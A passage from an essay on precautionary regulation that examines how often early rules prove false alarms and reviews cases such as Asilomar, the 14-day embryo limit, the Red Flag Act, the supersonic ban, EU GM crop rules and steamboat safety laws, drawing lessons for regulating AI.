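Hansen and his co-authors replied to Cox in the same issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*, and Hansen and Tickner still counted four false positives in their 2013 chapter. They concede that other researchers might classify the cases differently, but remain confident that genuine false positives are few. They say their method is transparent enough for others to repeat. The individual classifications are harder to check, because the chapter discusses only a few cases in detail and refers readers to Hansen's 2004 master's thesis for the reasoning behind the rest.

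The Scientific Alliance, a British advocacy group, published a cruder criticism on the Cambridge Network website. It called the confidence test subjective, which is fair, and objected to leaving the case of genetically modified crops open. But it also accused the researchers of treating the MMR scare as unresolved, when they had classed it as an unregulated alarm and cited large studies that found no link with autism.

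The false-alarm rate also depends on which cases are counted. Of the 88 cases, 11 could not have been regulatory false positives because regulators never acted, and another 32 have no settled answer.

| Cases included | False positives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 88 | 4 of 88 | 4.5% |
| Without the unresolved cases | 4 of 56 | 7% |
| Without the unresolved and unregulated cases | 4 of 45 | 9% |
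| Real risks and false positives only | 4 of 32 | 12.5% |

These shares are all fairly low, but they depend on the researchers' labels being correct. If Cox's criticism applies to seven of the 28 real risks, and those risks were absent, the share among the 45 settled cases would rise from 9% to 24%. If instead every unresolved risk proved absent, and regulators had acted on all of them, 36 of 77 cases would be false positives, or 47%. That assumption is extreme, because some of the 32 unresolved risks, such as the claim that fizzy drinks cause cancer of the oesophagus, were probably never regulated. But the range is too wide for "under 5%" to be quoted as a finding about the accuracy of regulators.

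The range may not narrow much over time, because it is usually harder to show that a risk is absent than that it is present. Hansen and Tickner note that the WHO's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. An early ban can add to the difficulty by removing the exposure that would have shown whether people come to harm, much as in Gans's model, where only deployment reveals the danger. The United States banned cyclamate, another sweetener, around 1970, and more than 40 years later Hansen and Tickner still listed it as unresolved.

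Regulators may still be entitled to act in such cases. In a 2003 judgment that Druzin and colleagues quote, the European Court of Justice accepted restrictions when studies are inconclusive but real harm to public health remains likely if the risk materialises, provided the measures are objective and non-discriminatory.

### Complaints are a poor sample of rules

Even if everyone agreed on how to label the 88 cases, we would not know how often early rules are false alarms. The researchers collected complaints, so their list omits any precautionary rule that nobody attacked in print, whether it was right or wrong.

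Drawing the sample from critics' examples could bias the result in either direction. Critics presumably look for the worst rules, so the sample might contain more mistakes than a random selection would. But companies also complain about sound rules that cost them money. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents suggesting that some firms recruit scientists, media experts and politicians to deny a risk whether or not it is real. If weak complaints are common, a low share of justified complaints mainly shows that the critics were unreliable.

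Hansen and Tickner also suggest that regulators raise few false alarms because they seldom act early. Courts, cost-benefit requirements and the threat of a fight with industry all discourage an agency from acting before it has strong evidence. This is plausible, but it weakens the claim by Hansen and colleagues that worries about false positives are not a reasonable argument against using the precautionary principle. A government that acted on weaker warnings would probably raise more false alarms than its cautious predecessors, and the 88 cases cannot be used to estimate how many more.

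A high rate of false alarms would not prove that early action was unwise, either. In the previous section's invented example, the government did better to hold back a model with a one in ten chance of being dangerous if nobody could withdraw it after release and the possible harm was large enough. A government that applied this policy to many such models would be right to do so, even though it would hold back about nine safe models for every dangerous one.

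The count also leaves out the benefits people lose when a rule is mistaken. Hansen and Tickner argue that all four false alarms encouraged innovation. For example, the swine flu programme led to a national disease surveillance system, and doubts about saccharin made room for other sweeteners. But they do not estimate what the same money and researchers would otherwise have produced, and they acknowledge that a full account of costs would have to include the alternatives.

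Nearly all the cases concern health or the environment, and many are about chemicals, foods or medicines. Scientists can test a chemical on animals and follow exposed people for decades, but they have no comparable way to find out whether a frontier AI model would have helped someone carry out an attack that never happened. Even a reliable error rate for chemical rules would therefore be a rough guide to AI rules.

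### The agency's collections of missed warnings

Hansen and Tickner's chapter is in the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, a European Environment Agency series that mainly studies false negatives. The first volume, published in 2001, covers the histories of hazards such as asbestos, PCBs (industrial chemicals), and BSE ("mad cow disease"). Its editors asked when the first credible warning came, what regulators did about it, and what their action or inaction cost. *Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of that volume, reports that effective action often came decades after the warning, and in some cases over a century after.

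BSE shows how a risk can stay unresolved because nobody investigates it. British scientists identified the disease in cattle in 1986. The agriculture ministry initially assumed that cows did not pass it to their calves, but research to check this began only in 1989, and eventually showed that they did. Meanwhile, the government kept reassuring the public that there was no evidence of harm. Zwanenberg and colleagues (2025), who also discuss BSE, argue that regulators in many countries and periods have scrutinised evidence unevenly, in ways that hide how much possible harm they could reduce.

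The editors chose their cases because people had given early warnings and regulators had failed to act. They also invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but received none that they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner claim that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives". The comparison is weak, because neither collection is a sample of decisions. With hindsight, a historian can easily find the scientist who was right about asbestos, but learning how far regulators should trust such warnings also requires counting the scientists who had similar evidence and were wrong, as with coffee and pancreatic cancer.

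The histories are much better evidence that missing a warning can do great damage and take a long time to correct. Tobacco is the most familiar case. But the volume does not show how large the net losses were, because its contributors found costs and benefits the hardest question to answer and its editors left out a general analysis.

### What a fair error rate would require

A fair study would start with a list of rules instead of a list of complaints, such as every restriction that an agency adopted over 20 years against a risk that was unproven at the time. It would also record what regulators knew when they acted, because a rule based on a vague suspicion should prove a false alarm more often than one based on strong evidence. The European Environment Agency distinguishes levels of proof from "scientifically based suspicion" to "beyond reasonable doubt", and in its second volume it stresses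 that the strength of evidence needed to justify precaution depends on the case. A separate error rate for each level would be more useful to a legislator than a single average.

Reviewers with no stake in the outcome would then sort the cases, ideally without knowing who had complained about them. They would require as much evidence to conclude that a risk was present as to conclude that it was absent, and would report the unresolved cases as a range.

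The researchers would also have to track the warnings that regulators did not act on. Suppose, with invented figures, that scientists issue 1,000 warnings, of which 100 are true. Regulators act on 80 warnings, including 60 of the true ones. A quarter of their rules are then false alarms (20 of 80), but they have restricted only about 2% of the harmless activities (20 of 900) and missed 40% of the real dangers (40 of 100). A researcher who studied the rules alone could calculate only the first figure. An opponent of regulation could accurately quote that figure, and a supporter could accurately quote either of the others.

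Errors also differ in size, so counting them is of limited use. An unnecessary label on a sweetener should not count the same as an unnecessary ban on a useful medicine. *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* criticises the habit of reducing a regulator's choice to whether to regulate, and prefers a formal analysis that weighs the consequences of each option. How long an error lasts matters too. Regulators caught the swine flu programme's error quickly, as Hansen and Tickner say they can with over-regulation, but the warning on saccharin lasted 23 years, and the FDA took about 15 years to start approving irradiation again.

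## What happened when regulators acted before harm was shown?

The harm a mistaken rule does depends heavily on how easily a government can correct it, and five early rules differ greatly in this respect. They are famous cases rather than a representative sample, so they are not a basis for estimating how often such rules succeed.

Only some of these early rules came before harm was shown. American scientists restricted recombinant DNA research, and European governments restricted genetically modified crops, because of hazards that nobody had observed. But steam engines had already killed people on British roads when Parliament restricted them in 1865, and tests had shown that sonic booms could damage windows before the United States banned supersonic flight over land. Britain limited embryo research because of a moral question that no experiment could settle.

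### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the altered bacteria might escape, colonise people and give them cancer. Nobody had seen anything like this happen, but scientists could not rule it out, and Berg postponed the experiment.

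In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Berg and his colleagues admitted that they were acting on potential risks and had few data. Their request had no legal force, but researchers complied, as far as anyone knows.

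About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger of each experiment. Laboratories would use physical barriers and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as copying genes from the most dangerous pathogens, would still have to wait.

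The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary open bench, to P4, a sealed facility of the kind used for the most lethal microbes, and three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, no more than one in 100 million of the weakened bacteria could survive outside the laboratory. DNA from a bacterium that already swaps genes with *E. coli* needed only P1 and EK1. DNA from monkeys and other primates needed P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3, because a virus hidden in it seemed more likely to infect people. The guidelines also banned six classes of experiment, including any deliberate release into the environment. Laboratories that broke the rules could lose their NIH funding, but for companies compliance was voluntary.

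Infectious disease specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that inserting foreign DNA could not turn the laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ. NIH scientists then tested the original fear by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice, which rarely if ever became infected. The NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and several more times over the next few years. By the early 1980s, most experiments were exempt or needed only the lowest precautions. The agency could change the guidelines by publishing a notice after taking advice from a standing committee. Members of Congress had introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 to put controls into law, and if one had passed, relaxing them would probably have taken much longer.

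Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to recombinant DNA research. We can't tell whether containment prevented one or the research was never dangerous. But no outbreak was traced to it after the NIH relaxed the rules either, which suggests that the original containment levels were stricter than necessary. For that reason, James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter.

The precautions slowed researchers down. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert flew to Porton Down, a British military laboratory with a P4 facility, to work on the human insulin gene, and later found that it had copied rat insulin by mistake. Scientists working with Genentech, a new biotechnology company, avoided the strictest containment levels by building the human gene from chemicals. American regulators approved the resulting insulin in 1982, six years after the guidelines appeared, so any delay to the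 field's first important medicine was probably short.

A more lasting criticism is that the scientists kept the agenda narrow. The organisers of Asilomar left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people, and the meeting mainly discussed how to stop bacteria escaping. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and then lifted the moratorium. The historian Susan Wright later argued that they had turned a political question into a technical one they could answer themselves. Berg replied, fairly, that a meeting of a few days could not have reached agreement on everything. But the agenda left out the gravest misuse of the technology, and the Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to develop weapons with the new methods. No laboratory guideline would have stopped that programme.

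People outside the field could contribute. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, paused the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of local residents, none of them in the field, to review the science. The board heard both sides for several months and recommended allowing the work with some extra safeguards.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

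The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978. Doctors could now create human embryos outside the body, and many people feared scientists would grow and experiment on them without limit. Others thought any such experiment was wrong. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on what the law should allow.

Embryologists could tell the committee that a line of cells called the primitive streak appears around the fifteenth day and marks where the body's axis will be. After that an embryo can rarely split into twins, so some people date the beginning of an individual from this point. The embryo still has no nervous system. These facts did not establish when an embryo deserves protection, and three of the committee's sixteen members opposed all research on embryos.

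In 1984, the committee's report recommended a licensing authority and a 14-day limit. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes Warnock as saying that the number wasn't drawn "out of a hat", but also that a clear limit was needed and "everyone can count up to 14". An inspector can check a date in a laboratory's records much more easily than whether an embryo has reached some disputed moral status.

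In 1985, a bill to ban embryo research won a large majority in an early House of Commons vote but ran out of time. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 instead allowed the research under licence from a new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). No licence may allow anyone to keep an embryo once the primitive streak has appeared or 14 days have passed, whichever comes first. Parliament kept this limit when it revised the Act in 2008. An opinion article at PoliticsHome criticises the lack of any other update in 35 years.

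For its first 26 years, the 14-day limit on human embryo research prevented almost no experiments, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule, which had begun to prevent experiments that scientists wanted to do.

Pressure to extend the 14-day limit has grown since. *Key Messages*, from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, says that scientists know relatively little about development after 14 days and hope to learn more about miscarriage and congenital disorders. The HFEA has recommended an extension, and the bioethicist in BioEdge's report wants the limit raised to 28 days. BBC Science Focus reports that most participants in a British public consultation supported some extension or modification, provided the new rules were robust. The consultation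 was for a research programme in human developmental biology, a field with an interest in extending the limit.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has since run a larger review. It planned to hear from about 200 people in community meetings and interviews and another 100 to 110 at a "citizens' summit", without asking them to vote. According to the Council's *Reviewing the 14-day rule*, the review aims to inform legislative reform, and its findings were due in summer 2026. Only Parliament can change the limit, and the Act does not require it to reconsider.

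The Netherlands has loosened a different part of its law. Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026) reports that the Dutch Senate voted 38 to 35 on 10 November 2026 to pass a law allowing scientists to create embryos for research. Until then they could use only embryos left over from IVF, which were too old for studying the first hours after fertilisation. The new law keeps the 14-day limit.

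Culture methods have improved since 1990, and supporters of an extension cite this progress as a reason to change the limit. But the primitive streak still appears at the same stage, so anyone who accepted the limit because of the embryo's status has no new reason to abandon it. Opponents can also fairly ask whether the promise made in 1990 meant anything if Parliament lifts the limit as soon as the limit stops an experiment. The best reply is that Parliament never weighed the benefits of research in the third and fourth weeks, because such research was not yet possible in 1990.

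Scientists have begun to build embryo-like structures from stem cells. A legal limit measured in days from fertilisation is hard to apply to them, because no fertilisation takes place. Participants in the consultation wanted these structures to be regulated too.

### Did the red flag hold back British cars?

Critics of regulation often cite Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, known as the Red Flag Act. Parliament was concerned about steam traction engines, some weighing 12 to 14 tons, on roads made for horses. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the *Washington University Law Review*, one member described in the parliamentary debates machines nine feet wide on roads twelve feet wide, another worried about frightened horses, and the Home Secretary said that fatal accidents had occurred. Horse-drawn carriage operators and railway companies also lobbied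 for restrictions, which protected their business.

The Act limited these vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Each needed a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Members had little evidence for these numbers. They proposed both 60 and 100 yards for the walker's distance, each as a minimum and as a maximum, and one member argued that vehicles would obstruct London's traffic less at ten miles an hour than at two. The Act covered every road vehicle not moved by animal power, so its rules for a 14-ton engine later applied to a one-ton motor car too.

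In 1878 Parliament made the red flag optional and let the person walking ahead of a vehicle come as close as 20 yards, but it kept the speed limits. The popular picture of a motor car crawling behind a compulsory red flag is therefore partly wrong. In 1896 Parliament stopped requiring a walker for light vehicles and raised their speed limit to 14 miles an hour, which officials then reduced to 12.

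*Boiler Wrecks* repeats the old claim that the Act made Britain lose its place in the car industry, but doesn't test it. The dates weaken the claim. Karl Benz patented his petrol car in Germany in 1886, so for the first 21 of the Act's 31 years there was no petrol car to hold back. French firms began selling cars in some numbers only around 1890. The Act could therefore have deprived British manufacturers of only about six years of domestic sales, at a time when car markets were tiny everywhere.

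A comparison with other countries weakens the claim further. In 1913 Britain made about 34,000 motor vehicles, France about 45,000 and the United States about 485,000. Germany, where Benz and Daimler had started the industry under no such law, made fewer than Britain. Britain overtook France in the 1930s. If the Act had determined how these industries fared, Germany should have been far ahead and Britain should not have recovered so well. American success had more to do with a huge market and Henry Ford's methods.

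British firms also had problems unrelated to the speed limit. The promoter Harry Lawson, who organised the Brighton run, bought up patents hoping to control the new industry and sold shares in companies that made few cars. In 1962, the economic historian S. B. Saul put much of the blame on engineers who preferred many small batches to standardised production.

The law's effect on steam cars is less clear. Someone in Britain might have built a light one in the 1870s if the law had let it go faster than walking pace. But British steam carriages had already failed commercially in the 1830s, when turnpike trusts charged them heavy tolls and railways took their passengers. In France, Amédée Bollée built fast steam carriages in the 1870s but sold few. The Act probably deprived British inventors of some experience and a few years' head start. It was still a bad rule for motor cars, but it does not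 explain the industry's later history.

*Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, adds, without giving figures, that many more people were hurt after 1896 because the law had kept them from learning how fast a vehicle could go. It also mentions that Vermont passed a similar law in 1894 and repealed it two years later, so a legislature could correct this mistake quickly when it wanted to.

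### The American ban on supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a cone of shock waves, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom when it passes over them. In the 1960s the United States was paying Boeing to develop a supersonic airliner, and opponents feared that regular flights would expose millions of people to sonic booms every day.

For six months in 1964, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested how people would react to sonic booms by exposing Oklahoma City to eight a day. According to Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?*, the agency logged more than 12,000 calls, mostly complaints, and more than 5,000 claims for damage. The share of residents who said they could live with the booms fell from 91% to 73%, and the share who were more than a little annoyed rose from 37% to 56%. The FAA treated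 the 73% as a vindication. But tolerance fell during the trial, so that figure probably overstated how many people would put up with the booms for years.

Congress stopped funding the supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from exceeding the speed of sound over the United States without special authorisation. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the FAA notice that proposes to end the ban, explains that the agency was concerned about noise but regulated speed because researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom and the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was poor. A speed limit was easy to enforce and removed the whole problem. The FAA also foresaw that aircraft might fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and it allowed special authorisations partly so that someone could demonstrate this.

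The FAA's ban on supersonic flight over land still stood more than 50 years after it was adopted. The agency added rules in 1978 to protect the coasts from booms made offshore. In 1990 it proposed limits on the noise supersonic aircraft could make at airports, but it withdrew them in 1994 because it wanted more research. Congress told the FAA in 2018 to modernise its policies, and in 2021 the agency simplified applications for test flights. Throughout this period it had the legal power to replace the speed limit with a noise limit.

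In June 2025 the president finally ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land by 3 December that year, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The agency published its proposal on 2 July 2026, seven months after that deadline, and took comments until 17 August. It had apparently issued no final rule by late 2026, and the ban remains in force until it does. A bill in Congress would set statutory deadlines.

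Under the FAA's proposal, an aircraft may fly at any speed if its sonic boom at the surface stays at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot. Reason's *Trump's FAA Moves To End the 50-Year Ban on Domestic Supersonic Flight* (2026) gives Concorde's peak as 1.94, nearly 18 times as much. The limit equals about 5.3 pascals, and Popular Science puts the thump of bass near the speakers at a concert at 6.5. Operators can show compliance through measurement or modelling if the FAA approves the method. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) notes that commercial service also needs a new standard for take-off and landing noise, and that environmental and noise groups are preparing to oppose the proposal.

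The ban's economic cost is uncertain. The ban confined Concorde mostly to ocean routes, but the plane also needed heavy subsidies, and a return ticket cost about $7,000. Because the ban was a speed limit, a quieter supersonic airliner would have been just as illegal, so manufacturers had no reason to design one. But according to Reason, engineers have only recently had computer models good enough to put the theory of boomless flight into practice. The ban's cost was therefore probably low in its first decades and higher recently. The only savings the FAA quantifies are about $2.4 million in paperwork.

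The evidence for the new limit has gaps too. Reason reports that the limit rests on research by Boom Supersonic, which wants to sell these aircraft, and that the company's technique depends on particular weather conditions. Popular Science objects that the FAA wants to lift the ban before anyone has tested how communities respond to the new aircraft. The Oklahoma City tests showed that people's tolerance can change over a few months, so a similar trial would be worth running before regular flights begin.

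### Genetically modified crops in Europe and the United States

The organisers of Asilomar had barely discussed releasing altered organisms, but by the mid-1980s companies wanted to plant genetically modified (GM) crops. Critics feared that these crops would carry new toxins or allergens, harm insects, or pass their genes to wild plants. Many also disliked the control that a few seed companies would gain over farming. Scientists had no evidence that GM food had hurt anyone, but few people had eaten any.

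The United States decided in 1986 that existing laws on food, pesticides and plant pests were enough to regulate genetically modified (GM) products, and that regulators should judge the product rather than the method used to make it. The Department of Agriculture did not fully follow this principle, because it often reviewed a crop only if its developer had used DNA from a plant pest. Companies usually consult the Food and Drug Administration before selling a GM food, though they are not required to.

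From 1990, the European Union instead required developers to get approval before releasing any genetically modified organism, whatever its properties. National governments vote on each application, but they have rarely reached the majority needed to approve or reject one.

The EU stopped approving new GM crops in 1998. In June 1999 five governments, including France's and Italy's, said they would block further approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing GM products. No law imposed this de facto moratorium. The BSE crisis had recently made Europeans distrust official reassurances about food. Between 2001 and 2003 the EU adopted the new rules, which required labels for any ingredient more than 0.9% GM, and in May 2004 it approved a GM sweetcorn. Since 2015 governments have been able to opt out of growing an approved crop, and 19 countries did so at the first opportunity for all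 or part of their territory.

The two approaches led to very different levels of GM planting. More than 90% of the maize, soybeans and cotton that American farmers plant is GM, and GM crops cover about 190 million hectares worldwide. European farmers grow only one GM crop, a type of maize, almost all of it in Spain and Portugal. Even in the mid-2010s it covered little more than 100,000 hectares. But GM crops still enter the EU's food supply through animal feed, because the EU imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year for livestock, most of it GM.

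The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 about the EU's moratorium on approving genetically modified (GM) products. American farm groups estimated that it cost them about $300 million a year in maize exports. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had caused undue delay, and that national bans in six countries were not based on proper risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether the EU could require approval in advance, so the EU kept its approval system.

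The findings on safety are fairly consistent. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a US National Academies committee report, found no substantiated evidence that GM foods were riskier to eat than conventional ones. It also compared trends in cancer, obesity, coeliac disease and other conditions in North America with those in western Europe, where people had eaten much less GM food, and found no pattern suggesting that the crops were a cause. Such a comparison could miss a small effect but not a large one. The European Commission's own 2010 review of 130 research projects concluded that genetic modification was not in itself riskier than conventional breeding.

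The American approach also had failures. In 2000 campaigners found taco shells containing StarLink, a maize that regulators had approved only for animals because it might cause allergies. Government scientists tested people who reported reactions and found no sign that the maize was responsible, but the recalls were expensive. Farmers who grew crops bred to tolerate the herbicide glyphosate also relied on it so heavily that resistant weeds became a serious problem. Neither harm came from the act of modifying a gene, so the European rules triggered by that act would not have been aimed at them, although a case-by-case review could consider them.

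Researchers still dispute whether Europe lost much by its caution. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies and found that the crops raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37% on average, with larger gains in developing countries. But the National Academies committee saw no sign that they had made American yields grow faster than before. Research did leave Europe. For example, the German company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina in 2012. Europe's low adoption also had causes besides regulation. British supermarkets began removing GM ingredients in the late 1990s because their customers did not want them.

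Hansen and Tickner classified GM crops as an unresolved case. On food safety, that classification now looks too cautious, and the fear behind the moratorium was probably a false alarm. Safety studies cannot settle the argument about labels and corporate control, because it does not depend on toxicity.

In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the GM rules covered gene editing, a technique that legislators had not considered. Gene editing can make a small change that might also arise naturally, without adding foreign DNA. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments provisionally agreed to treat many gene-edited plants much like conventional ones.

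### Why some rules were easier to correct

| Rule | Who wrote it | What the rule covers | Flexibility | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1976 | Biologists, then the NIH | Joining DNA from different organisms | Standing committee that reviewed the levels | The NIH |
| Embryo research, 1990 | A mixed committee, then Parliament | Keeping an embryo past a set day | None on the limit | Parliament |
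| Locomotives, 1865 | Parliament | Any road vehicle not moved by animals | None for lighter vehicles | Parliament |
| Supersonic flight, 1973 | The FAA | Speed | Permits for test flights | The FAA or Congress |
| GM crops in the EU, from 1990 | European governments, later with the European Parliament | The method of modification | Approvals now expire after ten years, but the system does not | The same bodies, on a proposal from the Commission |

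Technical expertise helped most when it came with a way to use new evidence. The members of Parliament who argued over 60 or 100 yards and the biologists at Asilomar were all guessing, though the biologists had better information. The biologists' guesses lasted only about two and a half years because the NIH paid for experiments and acted on the results. The FAA also employed many experts, but it kept its speed limit for half a century.

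Three of the rules regulated something easy to observe instead of the hazard itself: self-propulsion instead of weight and danger, speed instead of noise, and breeding method instead of toxicity. These substitutes worked until inventors produced things that had the observable feature without the expected hazard, such as a light car, a fast but quiet aircraft or a small genetic edit. A compute threshold is the same sort of substitute. Such rules can still be reasonable at the start. In 1973 nobody could have enforced a noise limit, and Warnock chose a number of days because an inspector could check it. But the easier a rule is to check, the more important it is that someone notices when it no longer matches the danger.

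Having the power to revise a rule did not ensure that regulators would use it. The FAA could have reopened the ban at any time, but for decades few people had much to gain from asking because nobody was building an aircraft that could meet a noise limit. The NIH, by contrast, heard constantly from thousands of scientists whose work its guidelines slowed. In Europe, companies wanted the rules changed, but voters did not, and governments could block a change. An automatic review date would have forced the FAA to re-examine the evidence, but it would probably have made less difference for GM crops, where the disagreement was political.

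Easy revision also has a drawback. Scientists who wanted looser DNA rules dominated the committee that advised on loosening them, and the government added more public members in 1978 partly in response to complaints about this. Parliament made the 14-day limit hard to change by putting it in an Act, to reassure people who would otherwise have supported a ban. If the agency could have extended the limit by publishing a notice, it might never have received permission to license the research.

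## What happened when regulators waited?

The US Congress passed its first steamboat safety law 22 years after the first deadly boiler explosion, and took another 14 years to pass one that clearly worked. Economists can measure the harm from waiting unusually well for steamboats because they have reconstructed both the deaths and the distances people travelled. The harm is much harder to estimate for the internet, where people still disagree about whether regulators could have done anything useful earlier.

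### Steamboats and the first federal safety laws

The first deadly explosion happened on the steamboat *Washington* in June 1816, during a trial run near Marietta, Ohio, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Many more followed on the Mississippi, the Ohio and the other western rivers, where boats used crude high-pressure engines. The pump that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat did. Crews kept the fires burning at each landing to save time, so the water level fell and the heat weakened the metal that the water no longer covered. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains that this is why most explosions happened at or near docks.

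Congress tended to take up boiler safety after a disaster and then drop it. In 1824 the *Aetna* blew up in New York harbour and killed 13 people, but a bill to look into banning high-pressure boilers did not pass. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate, in what historians consider the first federal research grant. Its team experimented from 1831 to 1836, and blew up boilers in a quarry as part of the work. They disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler turned into explosive hydrogen. The Institute published the results in instalments in its own journal but otherwise printed only 500 copies, and few people on the rivers knew of the findings.

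Engineers knew from experience that low water was linked to boiler explosions, even if they could not explain why. Congress could have acted on that knowledge in 1832, when a bill proposed to stop steamboat crews from building up steam at a landing without an adequate water supply. The bill failed, and Congress did not impose a similar requirement until 1852.

In April 1838 all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing about 150 people. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that July. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* recounts that the law required district judges to appoint inspectors who understood steamboats but had no financial interest in building them, and few people met both conditions. The law did not define a safe boiler or say how many lifeboats were "suitable", so each inspector decided for himself.

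In July 1852 the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson after racing a rival. It carried about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. The U.S. Congress passed a second Act 33 days later, which set many numerical requirements. The Act gave each main port one inspector for hulls and another for boilers. The inspectors had to test passenger boats' high-pressure boilers every year with water at one and a half times the working pressure. A new boiler of the standard size, made of quarter-inch iron, could work at no more than 110 pounds per square inch. Boilers needed a supply of water "whether such vessel is in motion or not", and every passenger needed a life preserver. Pilots and engineers had to prove their competence to get a licence.

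The Act applied its inspection rules only to boats that carried passengers. It did not ban racing, and it relied on local inspectors to apply the national standards.

### How many lives did the delay cost?

Langlois and his co-authors give yearly rates of explosions and deaths on the western rivers, along with estimates of how far passengers and crews travelled. Multiplying these out and grouping the years gives the following totals:

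| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1832–38 | 61 | 723 | 22 | 257 |
| 1839–45 | 61 | 450 | 10 | 77 |
| 1846–52 | 90 | 1,107 | 8 | 101 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 2 | 28 |

The second Act looks effective. Explosions fell from 16 in 1852 to 5 in 1853, even though people travelled further. The first Act is harder to judge. Langlois and colleagues conclude that it made no difference, because boilers had been getting safer since the 1820s. But their figures show little improvement between 1833 and 1838 and then a sudden drop in 1839, so the first Act may deserve somewhat more credit than it usually gets.

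They also argue that the unregulated industry was steadily becoming safer per mile. Explosions did become rarer, but each one killed more people, so the death rate rose between the early 1840s and the years just before the second Act.

If the death rate of 1853–60 had applied from 1839 to 1852, about 470 people would have died in explosions on these rivers instead of 1,557. On that basis, up to 1,090 people died because of the 14-year gap between the two Acts. The true number is probably lower, because some of the later improvement came from equipment that hardly anyone had in 1839. The "doctor" pump, which could feed the boilers while a boat was docked, became common only in the years before 1852. Glass water gauges became practical around 1850. In 1849 the government also printed 10,000 copies of a report that included long extracts from the Franklin Institute's study. The same method gives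 about 580 additional deaths if we count only the years from 1849 to 1852, when much of this equipment and knowledge was available.

These estimates leave out the eastern rivers, the Great Lakes, and deaths from fires and collisions. Other sources give much higher tolls. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* says seven boiler explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the Act. That toll is hard to reconcile with the 238 deaths the economists' figures imply for the western rivers in all of 1852. It may include other kinds of accident.

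The second Act did not prevent the worst disaster. In April 1865 the *Sultana*, certified to carry 376 people, left Vicksburg with a badly patched boiler and more than 2,400 aboard, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prisons. The boiler exploded near Memphis, and estimates of the dead range from about 1,200 to more than 1,700.

In 1871 Congress put steamboat safety under a central Steamboat Inspection Service. The new law set uniform qualifications for inspectors, extended licensing to captains and mates, and let inspectors limit the number of passengers. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) traces the Service back to 1852, when Congress created regional supervisors, so the 1871 law mostly strengthened an existing system. The law might not have saved the *Sultana*, because army officers had overloaded the boat in wartime and it was already breaking the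 rules in force.

*Boiler Wrecks* claims that steamboat safety needed no major reform after 1871, but the *General Slocum* fire counts against this. More than 1,000 people died when the ship burned in New York in 1904, weeks after an inspector from the Steamboat Inspection Service had approved its rotten life preservers. The Service was a central agency with detailed rules, but it still depended on its inspectors to do their jobs.

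### An industry that wanted rules

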